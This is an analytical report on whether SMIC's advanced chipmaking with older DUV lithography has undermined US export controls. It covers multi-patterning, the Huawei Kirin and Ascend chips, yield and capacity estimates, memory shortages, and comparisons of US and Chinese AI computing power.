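# Think-tank analysts on whether SMIC's DUV chipmaking undermines US export controls

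## What were the controls meant to stop, and how does SMIC make advanced chips without EUV?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China to keep the country from making advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI). The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made advanced chips anyway, using older machines. Analysts at American think tanks disagree about whether the controls have failed or have limited China to a small number of costly chips.

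SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. One of its customers is Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, which designs the Kirin processors in its phones and the Ascend processors for AI. TSMC of Taiwan, the leading foundry, made chips for Huawei until US rules stopped it in 2020. Foundries print circuits on silicon wafers with lithography machines, and the most important maker of these machines is ASML of the Netherlands. ASML's older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). The best of these, immersion machines, put water under the lens to print finer lines. ASML's newest machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. No other company sells EUV machines, and they may not be exported to China.

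Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has tracked the export controls from the start. He directed the centre's AI Governance Project in October 2022 and later its Wadhwani AI Center, and was a Senior Advisor there by December 2025, when he testified to the Senate in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. CSIS takes no policy positions, and its scholars differ. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting US leadership. Janet Egan was a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in August 2025, according to its *Export Controls* (2025). Analysts at the Institute for Progress and RAND have also joined the debate, as has the historian Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*.

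### How older machines print finer lines

Much of a chip's circuitry consists of parallel lines, and the distance from one line to the next, the pitch, largely decides how much fits on a die. Optics set a floor under half that distance. ASML gives the rule as follows:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the lens collects, and reaches 1.35 in the best DUV machines, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process and cannot fall below 0.25. A demanding but workable k1 of 0.28 gives a half-pitch of 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or 40 nm, and so a pitch of about 80 nm. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices* also put the limit at a 40 nm half-pitch in 2016, and TSMC later pushed single exposures slightly further, to a pitch of 76 nm.

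A 7 nm chip needs lines about twice as dense as that. (The node's name no longer measures any feature on the chip.) WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells* lists a pitch of 40 nm for the lowest and finest metal wires in TSMC's 7 nm process, which went into mass production in April 2018 on immersion DUV machines. TSMC reached that pitch by multi-patterning. In the usual version, the fab prints a set of lines, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away except where it clings to the two sides of each line. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls for each one. This halves the pitch, and the fab etches the finer pattern into the layer beneath. One halving takes 80 nm to 40 nm, and TSMC stopped shrinking its wires there to avoid a second.

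7 nm production without EUV was four years old and commercially proven when Washington wrote its 2022 rules. The next node, 5 nm, is harder. The Belgian research centre imec (2017) worked with a 32 nm pitch for the tightest metal layer of a 5 nm process, and a later imec announcement carried by EEJournal gave 28 nm. Both are below 38 nm, the smallest pitch double patterning can reach according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV*. A fab with only DUV machines must therefore use quadruple patterning, which halves the pitch twice, from 128 nm to 64 nm and then to 32 nm. This is physically possible, and SemiWiki calculates that quadruple patterning could reach a 20 nm pitch, fine enough even for 3 nm chips.

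These methods produce long, unbroken lines, but wires in a circuit have to stop and start, so each set of breaks needs more exposures. For its 32 nm layer, imec combined quadruple patterning with three further DUV exposures to block out the gaps, and called the result "cost-prohibitive". Replacing those three exposures with a single EUV exposure cut the wafer cost by 20 percent. An EUV machine can also print lines at a 28 nm pitch in one exposure, without halving the pitch.

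SMIC's newest process, N+3, sits between the two nodes. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis and measured its layers under an electron microscope (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*). The table compares their measurements with WikiChip Fuse's figures for TSMC.

| Printing with immersion DUV | Finest pitch | TSMC 7 nm (2018) | SMIC N+3 (2025) |
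|---|---|---|---|
| One exposure | 76–80 nm | Upper wires, 76 nm | Upper wires, 80–82 nm |
| Double patterning | 38–40 nm | Lowest wires, 40 nm | Next-to-lowest wires, 38 and 40 nm |
| Quadruple patterning | 20 nm in theory | Fins of the transistors, 30 nm | Lowest wires, 32.5 nm; fins, about 32 nm |

TSMC used quadruple patterning in 2018, but only for the fins, the upright ridges of silicon in each transistor. SMIC now also uses it for the wiring. The gain in density is modest, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre against 108 million for TSMC's N6, a refined 7 nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), an earlier teardown of the same chip, judged N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

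Each extra pass through the scanner adds time. ASML counted 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip made with immersion machines and 9 for one made with EUV alone. ASML sells EUV machines, so it has an interest in the comparison, but nobody in the industry disputed its direction. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* reports that an average fab needs 1 to 1.5 days for each mask layer, and that engineers expected 80 to 85 layers at 7 nm and perhaps 100 at 5 nm. That is roughly 80 to 130 days in the fab for a 7 nm wafer and 100 to 150 for a 5 nm one. Repeated passes for one layer also use scanner time that other wafers could have used, so the same machines produce fewer wafers per month.

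The extra steps can also lower yield. Patterns made in separate passes must line up to within a few nanometres, and in quadruple patterning three different dimensions must come out identical, or the transistors and wires vary across the chip. If each of the 25 extra steps in ASML's count spoiled 1 percent of the dies (a made-up figure), the longer process would produce 78 percent as many good dies as the shorter one. SMIC does not publish its yields.

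Most of the work that multi-patterning adds is deposition, etching and measurement, which require tools other than the lithography machine. Allen and Emily Benson point out in CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023) that US companies are the dominant or only suppliers in several of these categories. Working around the lack of Dutch EUV machines therefore made SMIC more dependent on American tools.

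### What Allen expected in 2022

The rules that the Biden administration issued on October 7, 2022 targeted that dependence. Allen explained them within days in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, which both defenders and critics have since used as a reference point. The essay described four "chokeholds", each meant to close a way around the one before.

The first chokehold stopped sales of the best AI chips, such as Nvidia's. Allen conceded that this alone would have been self-defeating, because it handed Nvidia's Chinese customers to Chinese designers. The second chokehold therefore targeted chip design, by tightening access to American design software and barring foundries anywhere in the world from making high-end AI chips for Chinese firms. The only remaining path, which Allen called complicated, expensive and risky, was to design the chips in China with pirated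 older software and make them there with older manufacturing technology. Huawei and SMIC later did something close to this. The third chokehold, on chipmaking tools, and the fourth, on the parts a Chinese toolmaker would need, were meant to block this path.

Allen wrote that Washington, which had long tried to stay two nodes ahead of China, was now trying to "actively degrade China's technological maturity below its current level". The rule covered logic chips at 16 nm and below, and Allen read it as an attempt to shut down SMIC's 14 nm production line. Advanced tools need constant repairs, spare parts and advice from the supplier's engineers, often on site, and he predicted that without this support Chinese fabs "may be forced to slow or halt production". Even if the existing lines survived, he thought new ones were unlikely to open soon.

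Allen cautioned that Chinese firms had seen the controls coming and bought far more tools than the market required, and that the consequences of that hoarding were "not yet clear". His essay also put SMIC at 14 nm, although TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm* had identified SMIC's 7 nm technology in a Bitcoin-mining chip, and SemiAnalysis reported in the summer of 2022 that such chips were shipping. China's "current level" was therefore already a node beyond the line that Allen expected the rules to shut down. Bitcoin-mining chips are small and repetitive, which makes them easier to make than phone or AI processors, so the finding was weak evidence of what SMIC could produce in volume.

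### What the rules cover

Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, distinguish export controls by whether they restrict the product (list-based), the buyer (end-user), the purpose (end-use) or the help that comes with a sale (services). The 2022 rule combined these types. It set a countrywide control on 11 types of tool used only for advanced production. Any buyer in China needs a licence for these tools, and a Chinese-owned buyer should expect a refusal. The rule set only an end-use control on the much longer list of tools that can make both old and new chips. SMIC could therefore still buy these dual-purpose tools for its 28 nm fabs, but it could buy neither kind for its 14 nm fabs.

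This arrangement depends on a tool staying where the buyer said it would. Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, describe an advanced SMIC fab and an older one joined by a bridge with an overhead track that could carry wafers between them. The fabs counted as two factories with different rights to buy equipment, although in practice they were one.

The foreign direct product rule addresses a different gap, goods made in other countries. It lets Washington claim authority over them if they contain or depend on American technology. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) explains how the October rule used it for AI chips, and argues that the United States needed the Netherlands and Japan to impose their own controls on chipmaking tools. Allen and Benson wrote that China would probably need decades to replace the lost American tools by itself,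 but could recover in a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

The Dutch government stopped licensing EUV sales to China in 2019, and in December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List of restricted companies. Broad US rules followed in October 2022. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to join them in January 2023, and the Dutch then restricted ASML's more advanced immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and above. In October 2023 the US closed gaps in the chip rules and extended its reach over foreign lithography machines. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, 140 companies, and tools useful for multi-patterning to the controls, and applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses a November 2026 rule that restricts Chinese use of advanced computing power over the internet.

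The Dutch export limit matters most for SMIC. A US government commission recommended in 2021 that the allies refuse to sell China any immersion machines, and Allen and Benson expected the 2023 deal to do that, but it fell short of a full ban. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that older immersion machines are "still highly capable" and still allowed into China, and Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to get them.

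### Three meanings of "undermined"

Analysts who disagree about whether SMIC has undermined the controls are often measuring different things. The simplest test is whether SMIC has made a chip at a node the rules were supposed to block, and the answer depends on which node is taken as the limit. SMIC had passed the 16 nm limit before the October 2022 rule set it, and the Kirin 9000S phone chip made this widely known in 2023. If the limit is 5 nm, teardowns of chips made on SMIC's N+3 process suggest that the company has not reached it. Allen told the Senate in December 2025 that SMIC had been "stuck" at 7 nm for years.

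A more demanding test is whether SMIC can make such chips in volume and at a bearable cost. This is closer to the aim of the 2021 commission, which wanted to slow Chinese production of 7 nm or 5 nm chips "at scale". The evidence consists of wafers per month, yields and prices, most of which outsiders must estimate. It is also hard to say what cost is bearable when the Chinese state pays part of it, because a government that wants its own supply of AI chips may accept a process that would bankrupt a commercial foundry.

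The last meaning, which bears most directly on the policy's purpose, concerns each country's total computing power for AI. SMIC is only part of this, because Chinese firms also import chips, smuggle them and rent computing power abroad. IAPS puts China's domestic output of AI chips in 2026 at 1 to 2 percent of US companies' output. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, counts all the computing power available to Chinese firms and finds a much smaller gap. It projects that with strict enforcement of US controls, the US lead would reach twelvefold in 2027 and be between fivefold and seventeenfold by 2030, depending mainly on how fast China's own chip production grows. SMIC could therefore decide the outcome of the third test by the end of the decade, even if it fails the second for years.

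Judging the controls by any of these measures requires a guess about what would have happened without them. Allen guesses that SMIC, which had reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, might now be at or near parity with the world's leading foundries. He has also argued that Huawei would be a "much more significant threat to Nvidia", as Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* (2025) reported. Others suspect that the controls drove China to build what it would otherwise have bought. Allen's testimony offers some support for this view. The memory-chip maker YMTC put more than 800 people to work on replacing American suppliers in 2019, when no significant US controls yet applied to it, because it feared that they would come. Allen accepts that the controls made China want its own tools more, but he considers whether they also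 helped China get those tools sooner a separate question. He points out that China came to dominate solar-cell equipment without export controls.

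## What did the Kirin 9000S phone chip show about the controls?

On August 29, 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro. According to Fortune (2024), its processor was much more advanced than US officials had thought possible. TechInsights and Bloomberg News took the phone apart and found a 7 nm chip, the Kirin 9000S, with features on the die that pointed to SMIC as the manufacturer. SMIC had made it without EUV, on a process it calls N+2. The Kirin had dense on-chip memory and a 5G modem on the same die, unlike the Bitcoin-mining chips of 2022, which were made on the earlier N+1 process.

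Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019. US rules then cut it off from TSMC and from 5G chips, and in early 2023 it told investors it hoped to sell 30 million that year. The Kirin 9000S let Huawei sell 5G phones again, and Chinese state media declared that "extreme suppression by the US has failed".

### Why the rules did not prevent it

Allen answered that claim in October 2023, in CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. He agreed that the controls had not achieved all their aims, since the 2022 rules were supposed to push SMIC back behind 14 nm and its best process had improved instead. But he did not conclude that the controls were strategically useless, because they still seemed to have kept China from making chips beyond 7 nm at a competitive cost, and beyond 5 nm at all. Proof that SMIC could do either would weaken his argument.

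Much of his explanation concerns rules older than those of October 2022. When the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it said it would normally refuse licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and would judge everything else case by case. Very few tools fit that description, because fabs can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment between 14 nm and the nodes just below it, industry sources told CSIS. Suppliers pointed this out in their licence applications, and Commerce often approved them. Reuters counted 188 licences for SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021. The rule also covered only goods of US origin, so American companies could ship some tools from Singapore or Malaysia without a licence. Almost the only tools the rule definitely blocked were EUV machines, and American companies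 are not the main suppliers of those.

SMIC had offered 14 nm production since 2019 and therefore owned nearly all the equipment it needed for 7 nm. In Allen's view, it still lacked skill in using that equipment in 2021. It had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, with foreign technical advice, and much of the development came well before October 2022.

The 2022 rules could still have cut SMIC off from new tools and parts, but SMIC had a stockpile of machines and possibly of spare parts. It could also buy from other countries. Japan's controls took effect only in late July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, and Dutch companies could complete deliveries under existing licences until January 1, 2024. Chinese imports of chipmaking tools rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial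 Times analysis that Allen cites. Industry sources also said that South Korean firms were selling spare parts and training Chinese staff.

The question of spare parts counts against the 2022 rules, unlike the wording of the 2020 rule or SMIC's head start. Allen told The Wire China in late 2023 that SMIC's progress challenged the assumption that losing parts and maintenance would cripple its fabs. Alan Estevez, the Commerce undersecretary, had restated his confidence in that assumption a few weeks earlier. Allen thought it would hold only if more countries joined the controls, above all South Korea. SMIC has since introduced a newer process, so the assumption looks weaker now.

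Nobody has established whether SMIC also broke the law to get its equipment. One industry source told CSIS that illegal diversion of parts and materials was "rampant", but others said that rumours of whole machines being diverted were entirely false. Allen wanted the US government to investigate, partly because allies would be harder to persuade if SMIC had bought only what the rules allowed.

Allen is harshly critical of the policy and wants the controls tightened. The United States, he wrote, had suffered essentially all the downsides of aggressive controls without getting all the benefits. It had frightened China into stockpiling and replacing American suppliers while still selling it much of what it needed to do so. He told The Wire China that selling China either nearly everything or almost nothing would be a consistent policy, but that this mixture was "the worst of all possible worlds".

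### How many chips could SMIC make?

Allen's volume figures are weakly supported. A single unnamed industry source told CSIS that SMIC's two advanced fabs in Shanghai could together process 35,000 wafers per month, and that about a third of this capacity was going to 7 nm chips. Unnamed industry sources also put the yield at roughly 50 percent, compared with the 76 percent TSMC had reached in its early 7 nm production in 2017.

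Others gave very different yields. Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch wrote in CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* that it could be as low as 15 percent. At the other extreme, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, argued for SemiAnalysis that the yield was good. They had heard from sources in China of a defect density of about 0.14, a figure that the industry normally gives per square centimetre. They also pointed to clean-looking structures in the teardown images and to reports on Chinese forums that the chip's performance varied little from phone to phone. The simplest model converts a defect density into a yield as follows:

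yield = e^(−die area × defect density)

Allen assumes 550 chips per wafer, which implies a die of about 1.15 square centimetres. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, about 85 percent of the dies would have no defect. A 50 percent yield implies 0.6 defects per square centimetre, more than four times as many. The defect density of 0.14 and the 50 percent yield could both be roughly right, because a die without defects can run too slowly or use too much power. Patel and colleagues said they did not know how many dies failed this way.

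The table applies each yield to a third of 35,000 wafers per month, at $10,000 per wafer, the price Allen says Apple paid TSMC for 7 nm production. SMIC's costs are probably higher.

| Yield | Basis | Working chips per year | Price per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Low case of Schleich and Reinsch | 11.5 million | $121 |
| 50% | Industry sources of CSIS | 38.5 million | $36 |
| 85% | Defect density from Patel and colleagues | 65.5 million | $21 |

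Huawei expected to sell about 20 million phones with the new chip in 2023, and 60 million phones in 2024, most or all of them with SMIC-made processors. At a 50 percent yield, SMIC could have made enough chips for 2023 but would have needed more wafers for 2024. At 15 percent, it would have fallen short in both years. Much of the argument over whether SMIC could produce "at scale" therefore depended on its yield, which no outsider knew.

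### Other readings of the same chip

On September 19, 2023, three weeks after the launch, Commerce Secretary Raimondo said that the United States had "no evidence" that China could make 7 nm chips at scale. Huawei's later phones showed that it could. The next April, according to Fortune (2024), TechInsights found a newer N+2 processor, the Kirin 9010, in Huawei's Pura 70. The Mate 70 followed late in 2024 with the Kirin 9020, also made on N+2. A company does not build three generations of flagship phones on a process that yields only a token number of chips. Schleich and Reinsch had predicted that production would be "unprofitable and unsustainable in the long term". Outsiders cannot check whether SMIC made money on the chips, but so far production has not proved unsustainable.

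Miller was less impressed by the chip than most. He wrote in the Financial Times in September 2023 (also available as Today in the Markets' *What the most ‘Chinese’ smartphone yet tells us about politics*) that SMIC usually trails TSMC by about half a decade, so its 7 nm chips had arrived "right on schedule". He added that they were probably competitively priced only because the state was paying. But he also called SMIC's output of millions of chips real progress and evidence that the controls were "far from watertight".

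Being on schedule is an awkward defence of the controls, though, because if SMIC was as far behind TSMC as it had always been, nothing Washington had done by 2023 had slowed it down. Miller's view of the chip could change with Huawei's output. According to notes by Geopolitechs on an October 2023 panel, he said the key question was how many 7 nm phones Huawei would make over the next 12 to 24 months.

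Patel and colleagues held that the controls were failing on both node and volume. They had heard that SMIC's first 7 nm fab would have 15 immersion machines by mid-2024. They assumed that each could expose 165 wafers an hour, half the speed ASML advertises for its latest model, and that every wafer needed 60 passes. Running without a break for a 30-day month, that comes to:

15 machines × 165 passes an hour × 720 hours / 60 passes = 29,700 wafers

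This is close to the 30,000 per month that they thought SMIC could easily reach. Maintenance would lower the output, but the authors also thought that only about 40 of the layers were critical and that older machines could handle some of the rest. The weak point of this calculation is the number of machines, which is hearsay. The authors predicted that SMIC would make a true 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026 if the restrictions did not change. They estimated that lithography without EUV would cost 55 to 60 percent more. Since lithography makes up only about 30 percent of the cost of a 5 nm process, the whole process would cost only about 20 percent more, before any loss of yield.

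CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* cites Huawei's Chinese-made chips as an example of a general rule that countries respond to export controls by creating replacements. The timing only partly supports this. SMIC announced both of its advanced fabs in 2017, before the United States restricted Huawei or SMIC, so it already wanted to make such chips. But the controls do explain why SMIC had Huawei as a customer, since Huawei had been happy to buy from TSMC.

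The technology writer Ben Thompson, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023), drew almost the opposite lesson. He argued that success at 7 nm with foreign machines could distract Chinese leaders from the slower work of learning to build their own. In that case, the phone would set back Chinese self-sufficiency. China would prove him wrong by building competitive lithography machines.

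### The Kirin 9030 and the 5 nm question

The prediction of a 5 nm chip was tested in late 2025, when Huawei put the Kirin 9030 in its Mate 80 series. Observers had guessed for months that SMIC had made it on a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' December teardown showed that SMIC had used N+3, which is not a true 5 nm process. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, a later reconstruction of how SMIC makes the chip, repeats that finding. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware, expected "significant yield challenges" from printing such tight wiring with DUV. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights judged N+3 good enough for phones but not viable for the much larger chips in AI data centres. These are engineers' expectations, since TechInsights has not published a measured yield.

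Allen's "stuck" remark to the Senate came only nine days before the December teardown. It is accurate about nodes, but SMIC has still made progress. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, SMIC cut the height of its standard circuit cells and the spacing of its transistor gates by 9.5 percent each between N+2 and N+3, which shrinks a cell's area by about 18 percent. The finished chip still performs like an Android flagship from three years earlier and uses far more power than its rivals. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts. Both Huawei's designs and SMIC's process contribute to that gap.

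SemiAnalysis was therefore right about the date but overestimated the density. In 2023 it expected N+3 to exceed 130 million transistors per square millimetre, and its own teardown found 113 million. The error doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable, because it assumed unchanged restrictions and Washington tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024. Afzal Ahmad co-wrote both the 2023 article and the 2026 teardown, which takes a milder view. STEEL Team and colleagues write that the controls "changed China's optimization problem rather than ending it", and that China is not closing the gap with TSMC, Samsung and Intel. They estimate that a future N+4 could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, but that this step would be harder than the last one.

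Miller's yardstick, SMIC's usual lag behind TSMC, gives the clearest sign of a slowdown. TSMC was making 5 nm chips for Huawei in 2020, so at that lag SMIC should have had its own by 2025, but it did not. The most likely reason is the lack of EUV machines, so the delay is better evidence that the Dutch refusal to license them worked than that the October 2022 rules did. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his 2025 testimony to the Senate, Miller saw "little evidence" that China's domestic chip production was close to catching up.

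Huawei plans to stack layers of circuitry, and Lin Qingyuan of the research firm Bernstein told the Financial Times that this "breaks the core narrative" of a Chinese industry "dead at 7nm" (*Huawei’s big comeback tests limits of US chip controls*). Stacking may well give Huawei better chips, but it does not make SMIC's process any finer, and the Kirin 9030 does not use it. Huawei's density targets also count every layer in the stack, as STEEL Team and colleagues point out. Counted the same way, a 2026 AI chip from the American company AMD would reach 460 million transistors per square millimetre, against Huawei's target of 295 million for 2031.

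STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry group, on the government's orders. Restrictions that name only SMIC will matter less once other companies can make the same chips.

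## How many AI chips can Huawei and SMIC make?

Huawei's Ascend AI processors are harder for SMIC to make than Huawei's phone chips because they are much larger. The Ascend 910B has a die of 666 square millimetres, nearly five times the size of the Kirin 9020 phone chip. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, joins two such dies in one package.

Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. The table applies the yield formula used above for the Kirin 9000S to three defect densities. The first is the density SemiAnalysis heard of in 2023. The second would give the 910B a 20 percent yield, and the third would give the Kirin 9000S a 50 percent yield.

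| Defects per square centimetre | Kirin 9020 (137 mm²) | Ascend 950 die (about 400 mm²) | Ascend 910B die (666 mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 83% | 57% | 39% |
| 0.24 | 72% | 38% | 20% |
| 0.51 | 50% | 13% | 3% |

In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025), Allen reported that SMIC's yield was about 20 percent for the 910B and 50 to 70 percent for phone chips. These figures fit the formula only roughly. A 20 percent yield on the 910B implies 72 percent on the phone chip, slightly above the reported range, while 50 percent on the phone chip implies only 3 percent on the 910B. Yields on large AI chips can be higher than the formula predicts because defects tend to cluster, which spares some dies, and because a processor with many identical cores can often still be used when one is faulty.

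Huawei has since made its AI dies smaller. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the 2026 Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A wafer has room for roughly 140 of these, so at 0.24 defects per square centimetre it would produce about 54 good dies, compared with 16 for the 910B. But the smaller dies also leave the 950 with less processing power than the 910C.

### Allen's account of SMIC's production

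TSMC, not SMIC, made many of the dies in Huawei's AI chips. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies for shell companies, which passed them to Huawei in violation of US controls. In April 2025, Lennart Heim of RAND put the number at about 3 million (*Chinese AI Will Match America's*) and estimated that they gave China as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100 chips. These dies show how badly enforcement failed, but not what SMIC can make. As late as October 2025, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies and Korean memory, according to the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). Claims about SMIC's own Ascend production therefore rest on unnamed sources and models of its capacity.

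Allen's sources said that SMIC was processing about 20,000 wafers per month at 7 nm. They rejected a February 2025 Financial Times report that the yield on AI chips had reached 40 percent. Allen suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that work at reduced performance, for which Huawei has few buyers. A 40 percent yield would double the output from the same wafers and put SMIC close to the 41.5 percent that TSMC achieved on Nvidia's 7 nm processors in 2020.

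At that point, SMIC was held back by a shortage of American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement, not by lithography. It already owned enough ASML immersion machines for 85,000 wafers per month across its two advanced fabs. The lack of inspection tools also kept its yield down, because engineers could not find the defects they needed to fix.

SMIC found the missing tools inside China. Two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American equipment after telling the suppliers it was only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. They had too few customers to use all of it, and some had never run. According to Allen's sources, SMIC negotiated a purchase in late 2024 and had the tools on site by early 2025, along with others from a Huawei fab in Dongguan. Moving them to an advanced fab required a US licence, but such end-use controls are weak against a buyer like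 SMIC, which was already breaking US rules by making 7 nm chips on American equipment.

With these tools, SMIC aimed to reach 50,000 wafers per month at 7 nm by the end of 2025. If it used them all for the Ascend 910C, the monthly output would be:

50,000 wafers × 80 dies × 20% yield = 800,000 good dies

800,000 dies / 2 per chip = 400,000 chips

400,000 chips × 75% surviving packaging = 300,000 chips

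If SMIC used all 50,000 wafers per month for Ascend chips, it could produce 3.6 million 910Cs a year. This figure allows for packaging losses. Joining the dies and memory in one package ruins about a quarter of the chips, according to Allen's industry sources. Allen did not expect SMIC to give its whole line to Ascends, since Huawei also needs phone chips. At 550 dies per wafer and a 60 percent yield, chips for 60 million phones a year would take about 15,000 wafers per month. The other 35,000 could still produce 2.5 million 910Cs a year.

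SMIC seems to have come close to its target. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (SemiAnalysis, 2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers per month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. They concluded that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck.

### The shortage of memory

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Each 910C takes eight stacks. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest maker of this type of memory, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026:

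2,000,000 stacks / 8 per chip = 250,000 chips

Those chips would need 500,000 good dies. Even at a 20 percent yield, SMIC could make them with about 2,600 wafers per month, or 5 percent of the capacity of a line that makes 50,000 wafers per month. The same forecast put Huawei's 2026 output at more than 5 million 910Cs if memory supply were unlimited.

Huawei has so far relied on foreign memory bought before the US ban. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that Washington was planning the ban, but the Commerce Department didn't announce it until December 2 and required full compliance only from December 31. Allen compared this slow rollout to a debate over a surprise attack that ended in a compromise, "attacking without the surprise". Samsung alone sold Chinese buyers 11.4 million memory stacks, 7 million of them in the last month before the compliance deadline. Patel and colleagues put the total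 from all suppliers at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips.

Chinese negotiators also appear to see HBM as the bottleneck. According to Patel and colleagues, they asked Washington to relax its HBM controls in the 2025 trade talks but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. Their requests may also reflect what they thought they could get.

### Estimates of total computing power

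Analysts have used figures like these to compare Chinese and American computing power. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) gave his estimate in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration wrote many of the controls. The Institute for Progress (IFP) updated its October figures, also in December, in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*

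| Estimate | What it compares | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim, April 2025 | All the AI computing power each country has | Counts chips from any source | US has about 10 times as much |
| IFP, December 2025 | Computing power each country gains from chips made in 2026 | No US exports to China and no smuggling | US gains 21 to 49 times as much |
| McGuire, December 2025 | Yearly output of Huawei and Nvidia | 2 million Ascends in 2026 and 4 million in 2027 (aggressive case) | Huawei makes 4% of Nvidia's output, then 2% |
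| Epoch AI, 2026 | Output of Huawei and Nvidia in 2026 | 1.5 million Ascends, using memory from all sources | Huawei makes under 4% |

IFP measures output in B300-equivalents, the processing power of one Nvidia B300. Its October report estimated US production in 2026 at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, working from Nvidia's revenue and its share of TSMC's packaging capacity. The report assumed that three-quarters of these chips would stay in the United States. For Huawei it averaged a low forecast from SemiAnalysis (62,000) and a high one from Bloomberg (160,000), then added half again for other Chinese designers:

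6,890,000 × 75% / 167,000 = 31

In IFP's December estimate, the lead is 21 times if American companies keep to 8-bit numbers and 49 times if they can fully exploit 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's newest chips run three times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, and IFP assumed that Huawei's chips could not use 4-bit numbers. The upper figure now looks too high, because the Ascend 950 handles 4-bit numbers at twice its 8-bit speed.

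Even 21 times is a best case for the United States. IFP calculated in October that if smugglers diverted 4 percent of American chips to China, roughly the share smuggled in 2024, the US lead would fall from 31 times to between 11 and 12 times. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told the Senate in June 2026 that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). Heim's ratio is smaller partly because he counted China's existing stock, which includes years of imports, while IFP's scenario has none. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reprints Heim's essay and adds no separate estimate.

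McGuire multiplied the performance in each company's published roadmap by an assumed number of chips. In his aggressive case, Huawei makes 800,000 Ascends in 2025, which he described as double the highest public estimates. But SemiAnalysis had forecast about that many that September, and Epoch AI now gives the same number. His aggressive case is therefore the better guide to 2025, and it still puts Huawei at only 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

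The estimates agree partly because they share sources. IFP and Epoch AI both rely on SemiAnalysis's figures for Chinese memory production, so an error in those figures would affect both estimates.

### What happened in 2026

Patel and colleagues forecast that without smuggled memory, Huawei's annual output of Ascend chips would fall from 805,000 in 2025 to about 300,000. Epoch AI instead estimates 1.5 million. More than 60 percent of the difference comes from Huawei finding a way to sell an AI chip without high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

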